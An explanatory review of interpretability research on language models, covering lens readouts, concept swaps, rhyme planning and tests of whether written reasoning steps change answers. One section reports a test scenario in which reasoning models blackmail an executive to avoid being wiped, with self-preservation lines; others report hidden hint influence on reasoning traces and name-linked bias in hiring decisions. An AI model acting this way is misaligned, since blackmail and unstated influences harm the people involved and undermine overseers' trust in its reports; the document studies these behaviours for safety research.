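One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. A swap succeeded if the model's top answer became the correct one for the replacement. This is stricter than checking whether the answer changes, since a swap that merely damages the model would rarely produce the right number of legs for an ant. The success rate was 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

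Such a swap could succeed even if the model doesn't use the intermediate concept. If the vector for "spider" partly overlaps with the vector for "8", and "ant" with "6", then swapping the animals would also swap the answers directly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model represents and uses the animal before it computes the number of legs.

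The outside reviewer accepts this argument for Claude, but found that in Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept on factual two-hop questions. The reviewer suspects that the facts were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were linearly related inside the model. If so, "France" and "Paris" could both come from a general direction for Frenchness, without one leading to the other. The reviewer found clearer support for the argument in tests with other languages and misspelled words, but could not reproduce the arithmetic and poetry results, possibly because of experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities.

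### How much of a probe's direction matters

The swaps show that lens vectors can change the answer, but other representations of the same concept might do so equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations on prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They approximated the resulting direction with up to 25 lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and treated the rest as a separate direction. The table shows the results of swapping each part on 90 two-hop prompts.

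| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The two concepts' lens vectors | 60% |
| The lens part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The last two rows are a form of mediation analysis. Changing the remainder can cause later layers to write the new concept into the lens part, which then changes the answer. Holding the lens part fixed blocks this route and removes most of the effect. So although the remainder contains 85% to 90% of what the probe detects, it has little influence on these answers except through the lens part.

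This result is a problem for treating a probe's direction as the representation the model uses, because most of the direction may consist of information that correlates with the concept but doesn't affect the answer.

### Which tasks depend on these representations?

The researchers next removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each token, across a band of layers, without choosing a concept in advance. They kept the vectors for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the intervention would not simply stop the model from saying its answer. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks at three intervention strengths, which differed in the range of layers affected.

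| Task | Effect of the strongest ablation |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment or grammar, picking the odd one out | Little or none |
| Two-hop questions | Accuracy close to zero |
| Analogies, decoding a simple cipher, open trivia questions, translation, summaries, sonnets | Well below the unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
| School mathematics problems | Much less damage with written reasoning than with direct answers |

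The mathematics result is especially relevant to reasoning traces. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down an intermediate result reduces the model's need to hold it internally. The same representation may therefore be essential when a model answers directly but less important when it writes out its steps.

The researchers describe the unaffected tasks as automatic and the affected ones as requiring flexible reasoning. This division is not entirely intuitive, because multiple-choice exams and open trivia questions both rely on remembered facts, yet only the trivia scores fell. Part of the difference may be that trivia questions require the model to produce an answer instead of recognising one. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will depend on these representations. They propose that "automatic" could be defined as not depending on these representations,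 but then the ablation could no longer count as evidence that automatic tasks don't depend on them.

### Spanish in four tasks

The experiment that replaced "Spanish" with "French" most clearly separates what can be read inside the model from what the model uses, because the readable information stayed the same and only the task changed. Sonnet 4.5 received a short passage whose language was obvious but never named, followed by one of four kinds of task. The researchers checked whether the language's name appeared in the lens, then swapped it for the name of another language. The table gives the results of the Spanish-to-French swap for one Spanish passage.

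| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contained a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks. When the task was to name the language or infer something from it, the answer changed to match the swap on essentially every trial. The swap had little effect when the task was to continue the passage or detect the foreign sentence.

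"Spanish" behaves like component P from the pens example in two tasks and like component Q in the other two. So whether a model uses a piece of information depends on the task as well as the component.

Although the swap had no effect, the model could hardly have continued the passage in fluent Spanish without using information about its language. The swap changed only the two lens directions, and the rest of the activation still contained plenty of evidence that the text was Spanish. The experiment shows that the model did not need the copy of this information that the lens reads.

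A further experiment showed that a concept's role can also depend on depth. The researchers used 63 sentences that implied a concept. For example, one described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and they asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" between layers 38 and 54 left the model able to name France. But when asked to name a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often as it did without the removal. Removing the vector between layers 75 and 92 made "France" less likely in both tasks. If the researchers had tested only the naming task at the earlier layers, they would have concluded that the early representation did nothing.

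### Counting characters

In the Spanish experiment, the lens showed information that some tasks did not need, but it can also miss information that a task requires. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with fixed-width lines and asked it to continue the text with the same line breaks, say how many characters a line contained, or give the first letter of that number.

The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens during this task, and a swap that changed every number in the forties to the corresponding number in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of the length written as a word, numbers appeared at even more positions, although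 the model never wrote one, and the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The same pattern held across eleven passages.

The three tasks rely on the same fact about the text, but the model only converts it into a form the lens can read when it has to report the number or calculate with it. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information or is not using it.

### When swaps fail

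If a lens vector is a general-purpose representation of a concept, the same swap should work for many questions about it. For example, when the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the answers for China. They then tested 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, with 12 swaps for each.

Only 76 of the 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Month swaps sometimes worked, and animal swaps rarely did. After most failed swaps, the model still gave the correct answer for the original concept.

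Swaps failed mainly where the original concept was weakly present in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that number swaps may have failed because the model calculates with small integers somewhere the lens does not reach, or because it represents them in directions that differ from the lens vectors for the number words. The swaps cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the failures do not show that the model lacks an intermediate number. This is a significant gap for research on mathematical reasoning, although the lens did show 21, 42 and 49 in the right order in the Opus 4.5 example, and activation patching identified the same depths.

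Another limitation is that each lens vector belongs to a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so the lens shows only the fragment "black". "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot". The researchers tried to solve this with a template lens, for which Claude wrote passages that led naturally to each of about 12,700 common words. They averaged the model's activations just before the word $w$ to get $\mu_w$, and computed its direction as

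$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages and $\lambda$ is small. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed a composer's nationality from Russian to German. On two-hop questions, the template lens worked about equally well for bridge entities of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens did much worse on the longer ones.

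The template lens uses only observed activations, with no gradients or interventions, and a mathematical result called Stein's lemma shows when this should be enough. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model says $w$ when the activation is $x$. If activations follow a normal distribution and $g$ depends on nothing but $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x - \mu)] = P(w)\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

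The left side is a causal quantity, the average effect of a small change to the activation, while the right side comes entirely from correlations. Under these conditions, the two kinds of evidence would give vectors that point in the same direction but may differ in length.

Real activations are not normally distributed, and the next word also depends on the activations at other positions. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes gives the answer too early. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that some form of causal measurement would improve the template lens.

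### Newer lenses and other models

Later versions of the lens are designed to reduce the noise in its readouts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and averages the gradients separately for each cluster. It then combines the averages using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that produce poor readouts. It also uses the gradient rules of relevance propagation, taken from another variant, the R-lens. In tests they describe as preliminary, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either the original lens or the R-lens.

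Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to models that process images. They represented each concept by a set of words instead of a single word, and interventions generally had stronger effects as the sets grew. This suggests that at least some swaps fail because one word's vector captures too little of the concept.

It is less certain how well the results carry over to other models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated eleven groups of intervention experiments on three open models: Qwen, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro and Huginn run the same layers several times. The models succeeded on different groups of experiments, and the differences corresponded to how the models were trained rather than their size.

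### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets provide a test in which the intermediate result is a word the model has not yet written. In Sonnet 4.5, after a first line ending in "night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead. The replacement changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, which is good evidence that the model was using the planned word to choose what came before it.

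In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether open models plan in the same way. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They had each model complete 1,200 couplets and trained linear probes to predict the final rhyming word from activations at different positions, including the line break before the second line.

The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict a word eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. They did far better at the line break in a couplet. In the largest model of each family, they also did better there than at the first word of the second line, so proximity to the rhyme does not fully explain the result. The advantage increased with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3, it was present at every size and rose from 0.11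 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui paired first lines that called for different rhymes, such as the same line ending in "fright" or "fear". While the model completed one couplet, they replaced its activations at a single position with those from the other couplet. The table shows how often the completion then rhymed with the other first line when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

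| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme in response to the patch at the line break. At least in the larger sizes, the other models also had information about the rhyme there, but they relied on the word at the end of the first line throughout. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may collect information about the rhyme because it attends to that word, without any later computation using it. Steering gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

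Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui do not know what in the Gemma model's design or training sets it apart. Their result might also explain why the outside review could not reproduce Anthropic's poetry experiment on a Qwen model, although that model was newer than the ones they tested.

Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. In early layers, patching the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme, but patching the line break did not. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect moved from the word to the line break, where the rate of redirected rhymes peaked at 63% in layer 33. They traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they used path patching to send the other rhyme only through these heads, the rate was 57%, about 90% of the peak. They could not have found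 the heads by patching them individually, because no single head had a measurable effect.

The failed patches have the same limitation as the swaps that left the continuation in Spanish. The original rhyming word was still in the first line, and later tokens could attend to it directly. The patches show that information at the line break does not override that word, but a model might still use it if the word were unavailable. The positive result comes from only five pairs of first lines with 20 completions each, and at layer 33 the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. Ma and Rui add that patching does not show whether Gemma-3-27B normally reads the rhyme from the line break or does so only when an experimenter inserts a different one.

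## Which written reasoning steps change the answer?

The experiments on capitals, spiders and rhymes changed numbers inside the network. When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can also change the text. They can delete a sentence, replace it or have the model sample a new one, then let the model continue and record its answer. Most researchers treat each sentence as one step, because a token rarely expresses a complete step and a paragraph often contains several.

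A model could reach an answer while processing the question and then write reasoning that supports it, so the steps in a trace may not have produced the answer, even though they come before it. Early experiments on traces tried to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a written explanation reflects what produced the answer.

### Cutting traces short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks. Its reasoning traces averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut the trace after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. If the answer already matched the one from the complete trace, the remaining sentences had not changed it. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the assistant continued from there.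 The table gives the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers intervened.

| Task | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
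| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The assistant's answers depended most on its written reasoning in the two tasks where it did worst without that reasoning. Larger models, which need written steps less often, produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. The accuracy gained from reasoning was a poor predictor of how much the answers depended on it. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, presumably because it corrected some answers and made others wrong.

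Lanham and colleagues also replaced the trace with rows of dots, which gave the model extra tokens to compute with but no content. Accuracy did not improve. Paraphrasing the trace made little difference, so the trace's benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the wording.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased prompts toward a particular answer. Macar and colleagues cite this work for the finding that a hint can change a model's answers even when the trace never mentions the hint. Such a trace would contain an argument for the answer but leave out the hint that helped cause it.

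These tests show that some traces affect the answer more than others, but they are less informative about individual sentences. Cutting a trace short shows what the model would answer at that point, but not what it would have answered if the reasoning had continued. If a mistake in the trace leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have used the trace and corrected the mistake.

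### Resampling one sentence at a time

In *Thought Anchors* (June 2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues introduced a method that lets the reasoning run to its end. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

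For a sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 rollouts that kept the sentence and 100 that began just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. The new sentence often means the same as the old one, in which case the comparison reveals little. They therefore kept only the rollouts in which the two sentences differed in meaning, as judged by a separate model that converts sentences into vectors. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

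$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence, $A'$ is the final answer with a new one, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they separate.

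Suppose that a trace for the pens problem includes the sentence "First I should find how many pens there are." If 90% of rollouts with this sentence end in 10 and the rest in 18, but rollouts with a different sentence split evenly, its importance is

$$0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51.$$

Sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty, including those that backtrack, had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recall a fact or do a calculation. The same pattern appeared in a smaller Llama model. When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced the model to answer right after each sentence, as in the earlier truncation tests, calculations had the largest effect.

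These results are compatible. A calculation may be essential to the answer, but once the model has chosen a method, it usually carries out the calculation in any rollout. Replacing the sentence with the calculation has little effect, because the model writes the same result soon afterward. A plan is less predictable from what comes before it, and a different plan can lead to a different answer.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each, but the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of rollouts reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. That sentence had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, although it contains no intermediate result. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13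 does not reveal this importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

Bogdan and colleagues also used the same rollouts to measure how much the presence of one sentence changed the probability that a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, would appear. In a problem about printed page numbers, the remark that a difference seemed quite large raised the probability of a later check by 0.32. A sentence that added up the digits lowered the probability of one later check by 0.22.

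### Attention between sentences

Resampling treats the model as a black box. Bogdan and colleagues added two methods that use attention. The first measures attention without changing it. For each attention head, they averaged the attention that each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Some heads spread their attention widely, while others concentrate it on a few earlier sentences. They call the second group receiver heads. Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks.

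In the second method, the researchers intervened by blocking all attention to one sentence. They kept the rest of the text fixed and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The result is closer to a direct effect, whereas resampling measures the total effect.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
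| Attention from receiver heads and blocked attention | 0.19 |
| Blocked attention and resampling | 0.20 |
| Blocked attention and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

Bogdan and colleagues regard this agreement as substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlations were positive in nearly all the traces, but they are too weak for one method to replace another, because at a correlation of 0.2 one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The attention scores also depend on a sentence's position in the trace, and blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

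### When a removed idea comes back

Replacing a sentence does not necessarily remove its idea. The text that prompted the idea is still there, so the model may write the idea again a few sentences later. If a researcher replaces "there are 12 pens at the start", the model can easily work out the 12 again from the boxes. The answer then stays the same, and the idea looks unimportant even if the model needs it.

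In October 2025, Macar and colleagues proposed a measure of this persistence, which they call resilience. They resample from the sentence onward and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they move to that point and resample again. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives. They also defined a stricter version of importance:

$$\mathrm{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

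It uses only rollouts in which no later sentence $T_j$ repeats the idea.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a test scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail him in response. For each of four open reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

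Some traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which seem to explain the blackmail. These self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance under the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes were equally likely, a divergence of 0.002 would mean a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, scored higher. The ordinary measure had given all the categories similar scores.

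The stricter measure also has a weakness, because it selects rollouts by what happens after the intervention. A rollout that never mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever effect the original sentence had. This selection probably inflates the measured importance of plans. It is less of a problem for the self-preservation result, since it would be more likely to raise a score than to lower it.

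The low scores suggest that the self-preservation sentences were mostly commentary on a decision that did not depend on them. The threat of being wiped may still have mattered, because the emails describing it remained in the prompt in every rollout and the model could respond to them without stating a wish to survive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive evidence about self-preservation.

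### Handwritten sentences and the model's own

Researchers can also insert a sentence with a chosen meaning. An insertion is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. To compare the two, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences, such as doubts or ethical concerns, that might deter a model from blackmail or from reporting the executive's misconduct. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from another model or from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many continuations at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

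Off-policy insertions mostly had effects close to zero, while on-policy insertions had much larger effects and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. The researchers also checked how the reasoning continued right after each insertion, and repeated this on mathematics problems. The table shows how often the model continued as if nothing had been inserted.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Reporting misconduct | Mathematics |
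|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

A model computes the same probabilities for a given text whether it wrote the text or a researcher pasted it in, so the advantage of on-policy sentences must come from what they say and how well they fit the context. The model can continue as before after "But wait, is this really the right approach?", which could appear anywhere. That is harder after "However, that's speculative", because it responds to the particular idea the model has just raised.

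In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones, but the resampled sentences still had a slightly larger average effect on the text that followed. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Handwritten edits can therefore understate the influence of a reasoning step, by an amount that depends on the task. The mistakes in the 2023 experiment were also off-policy, since a different model wrote them, which may partly explain why the answers seemed to depend so little on the trace.

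### How a hint works through the text

Macar and colleagues tested whether hints affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions them. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they selected a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

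They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first $i$ sentences of the trace and sampled 100 completions from the model. They repeated this for every $i$ to follow the hint's influence through the trace. The procedure resembles activation patching, with text in place of activations, and also measures an indirect effect.

The share of rollouts ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers chose traces that ended in that answer and a longer excerpt contains more of the argument for it. But the gradual shape suggests that the hint influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, as opposed to a false story written around a fixed answer.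 If they are right, a person checking such a trace may not find any single sentence that shows the hint's influence.

Ranking sentences by the answers they accompany can be misleading, as a related experiment shows. Qwen3-8B read résumés for a technology job and decided whether to interview each candidate. Of the traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no", 99% ended in a rejection, but writing that sentence had almost no effect on the decision because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. By contrast, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the acceptance rate by up to 7.5 points. The model also wrote some sentences more often for some names than for others. When names typical of Black women were compared with names typical of white men, the differences in frequency correlated weakly with the sentences' effects on the decision ($r =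 0.25$), although the traces almost never mentioned race or gender.

### Testing sentences without full rollouts

Resampling a whole trace takes a lot of compute. For a trace with 144 sentences, 100 rollouts per sentence means 14,400 rollouts. If the rollouts average half the length of the original trace, the model has to generate about 30 million tokens.

AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced in June 2026, generates no new text. The method deletes one sentence at a time and measures how much less probable each later sentence becomes. Because the text already exists, one forward pass gives the probabilities of all its tokens. The researchers fit a linear model for each sentence $y_t$:

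$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log P(y_t \mid \text{earlier text}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbf{1}[\text{sentence } \tau \text{ is present}].$$

The left side is the average log probability per token, and the sum includes the sentences of the question. The coefficient $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the importance of sentence $\tau$ for sentence $t$. In the default version, without regularization, it is the drop in log probability when sentence $\tau$ is missing. If deleting "there are 12 pens" lowers the average for "12 − 2 = 10" from −0.1 to −0.4, the importance is 0.3. The method needs one forward pass for each sentence in the question and the output, or around 150 for a trace of 144 sentences.

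Wei and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting the highest-ranked sentences together and measuring how far the probability of the later sentence fell. AttriCoT did better than blocking attention in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and much better than asking a language model to rank the sentences. This test somewhat favours AttriCoT because it uses the same kind of deletion and the same outcome as the method. The study did not compare the scores with resampling.

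The scores also measure something narrower than resampling does, because they concern the exact words of one trace. A deletion can lower the probability of a sentence even if the model would still have expressed the same idea differently. If the trace states a result twice, deleting either statement alone may have little effect. A variant that also deletes pairs of sentences improved the test results only slightly, but its linear model has no term for the interaction between the two sentences.

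Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, used a method between the two. They deleted one step and had the model regenerate a single later step, always choosing the most probable token so that random sampling could not cause a difference. A language model then judged whether the new step differed in meaning from the original. They applied this to 30 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple arithmetic problems. They also asked 80 people with university degrees to guess which deletions had changed a later step. Each of 50 questions showed a target step and four earlier steps, only one of which changed the target when deleted.

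The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. The most popular choice was right on only 40% of the questions. People did better on DeepSeek-R1's traces (38%) than on Qwen's (21%). Experience with AI made no measurable difference.

Part of this failure may come from what the test counts as a dependency. In one example, the target step was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without that remark, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find", but it could have stated the sprint length a sentence later, because that length came from the problem. Since the test stops at the regenerated step, Levy and colleagues show that readers cannot easily predict how a trace will continue after a deletion, but not that readers misjudge which steps the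 final answer needs.

### Models trained with reinforcement learning

Several of these experiments used distilled models, which learn to reason by imitating a stronger model's traces. Other reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared how much the answer depends on the written reasoning under the different kinds of training. In one condition, they replaced the reasoning with random reasoning. In another, they kept the reasoning fixed but added a misleading remark to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In what they call the ideal structure, replacing the reasoning significantly lowers accuracy, but adding the misleading remark does not.

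| Training | Number of models | Tasks with the ideal structure |
|---|---|---|
| No special training for reasoning | 5 | 30% |
| Distillation | 3 | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, alone or with other methods | 2 | 83% |

These models also differ in size and design, but three of them share a 32-billion-parameter base model. Of these three, the one trained with reinforcement learning had the ideal structure on five of six tasks, compared with three each for the distilled and ordinary versions.

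In a more controlled test, Fu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a 3-billion-parameter model. The number of tasks with the ideal structure rose from one of six to four. However, the average effect of replacing the reasoning fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7% of the largest possible drop in accuracy. The improvement came from a smaller effect of the misleading remark, which fell on average from 7.5% to 5.5%. Training therefore made the model harder to distract on most tasks, but did not make its answers depend more on its reasoning.

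The categories also depend on statistical significance, and therefore on the number of questions. Before training, the remark had a 3.8% effect on a 204-question logic test, which counted as no effect. A 3.1% effect on a 600-question test counted as a real one.

Repetition can hide the role of an earlier step. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long trace and then a shorter worked solution. On multiplication problems, replacing the long trace with random text lowered its accuracy only from 99.0% to 98.8%, while replacing the worked solution lowered it to 65.2%. The solution stayed fixed when the trace was replaced, so the 0.2-point drop measures only the trace's direct effect. The trace may still have been essential for producing the solution.

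### From sentences to components

Resampling measures how much a sentence affects the answer, but it does not identify which parts of the network are responsible. Replacing a sentence changes the activations in every layer at its positions and at all later ones, so the measurement combines the effects of components that led the model to write the sentence with those of components that use it afterward.

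Research on receiver heads is one attempt to connect the two levels, but the evidence that these heads matter is modest. Bogdan and colleagues removed the 512 of the model's 1,920 attention heads that concentrated their attention most. Accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64.1% to 27.7%. Removing 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37.3%, so most of the drop came from losing that many heads, regardless of which ones. When they removed 256 heads, accuracy was similar for both kinds of head.

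A sentence and the component that holds its result can also differ in importance. In the pens problem, "3 × 4 = 12" would probably score low under resampling, because nearly every rollout includes the calculation in some form. Component P, which holds the 12, would still be essential.

A sentence can affect the answer through more than the meaning of its words. The activations at its token positions can also contain information that the sentence does not express, such as a result the model has computed but not yet written. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the activations while keeping the words the same.

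## Does the answer depend on the hidden states behind the written steps?

Activation patching can change the activations behind a written step without changing its words. But a run with written reasoning can be hundreds of tokens longer than a run without it, so researchers have to choose which run supplies the activations, which positions receive them, and how to match positions between the two runs.

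Suppose a model solves the pens problem by writing "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10". A researcher could replace the activations at these tokens with those from a run that answers directly, and check whether 10 becomes less likely. This is a noising test, but the direct run has no token that corresponds to the written 12. The reverse test would copy the activation at the written 12 into the direct run and check whether the model now answers 10. To make the positions match, the researcher could instead use two runs whose reasoning has the same layout but different numbers.

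### Overwriting the reasoning tokens

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore took the noising approach. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, gave a model two prompts with the same question, one of which also contained supporting text. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with those at the same token numbers in the shorter prompt. They measured the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer, $\Delta_R$, counting any rise as zero. As a control, they patched equally many random positions outside the reasoning and averaged the fall, $\Delta_C$. Apart from small adjustments for tiny values, their index is

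$$\mathrm{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_R - \Delta_C)}{\Delta_R + \Delta_C},$$

and they call 1 − CMI the bypass score. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.5. So do falls of 0.006 and 0.002, which barely change the answer's probability. The index therefore measures how specific the effect is to the reasoning tokens, regardless of its size.

The table gives results for some of the models on 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

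| Model | Index, averaged over layers | Layers with an effect, average per question |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | 1.9% |
| phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0.0% |

Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, and Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning explains this. On ten questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, the index was zero for 17 of the 20 answers tested and below 0.01 for the other three. On 20 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, DialoGPT-large averaged about 0.37. Its scores ranged from zero, on five problems, to 0.87.

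The low scores are weak evidence that models ignore their own reasoning. The TruthfulQA prompts contained an instruction to think step by step but no reasoning. The supporting text in StrategyQA was facts and evidence supplied with the dataset. Only the GSM8K prompts contained worked reasoning, and it came from a stored file, so the model did not write it during the test.

Matching tokens by position is also a problem. Token 60 might be part of a calculation in the long prompt and part of "Final answer" in the short one, or the short prompt might have no token 60. In the control, patching a question token changes nothing, because both prompts begin with the same question and a token's activation depends only on the text up to that token. This flaw makes the control's effect too small and the index too high, so it cannot explain the low scores.

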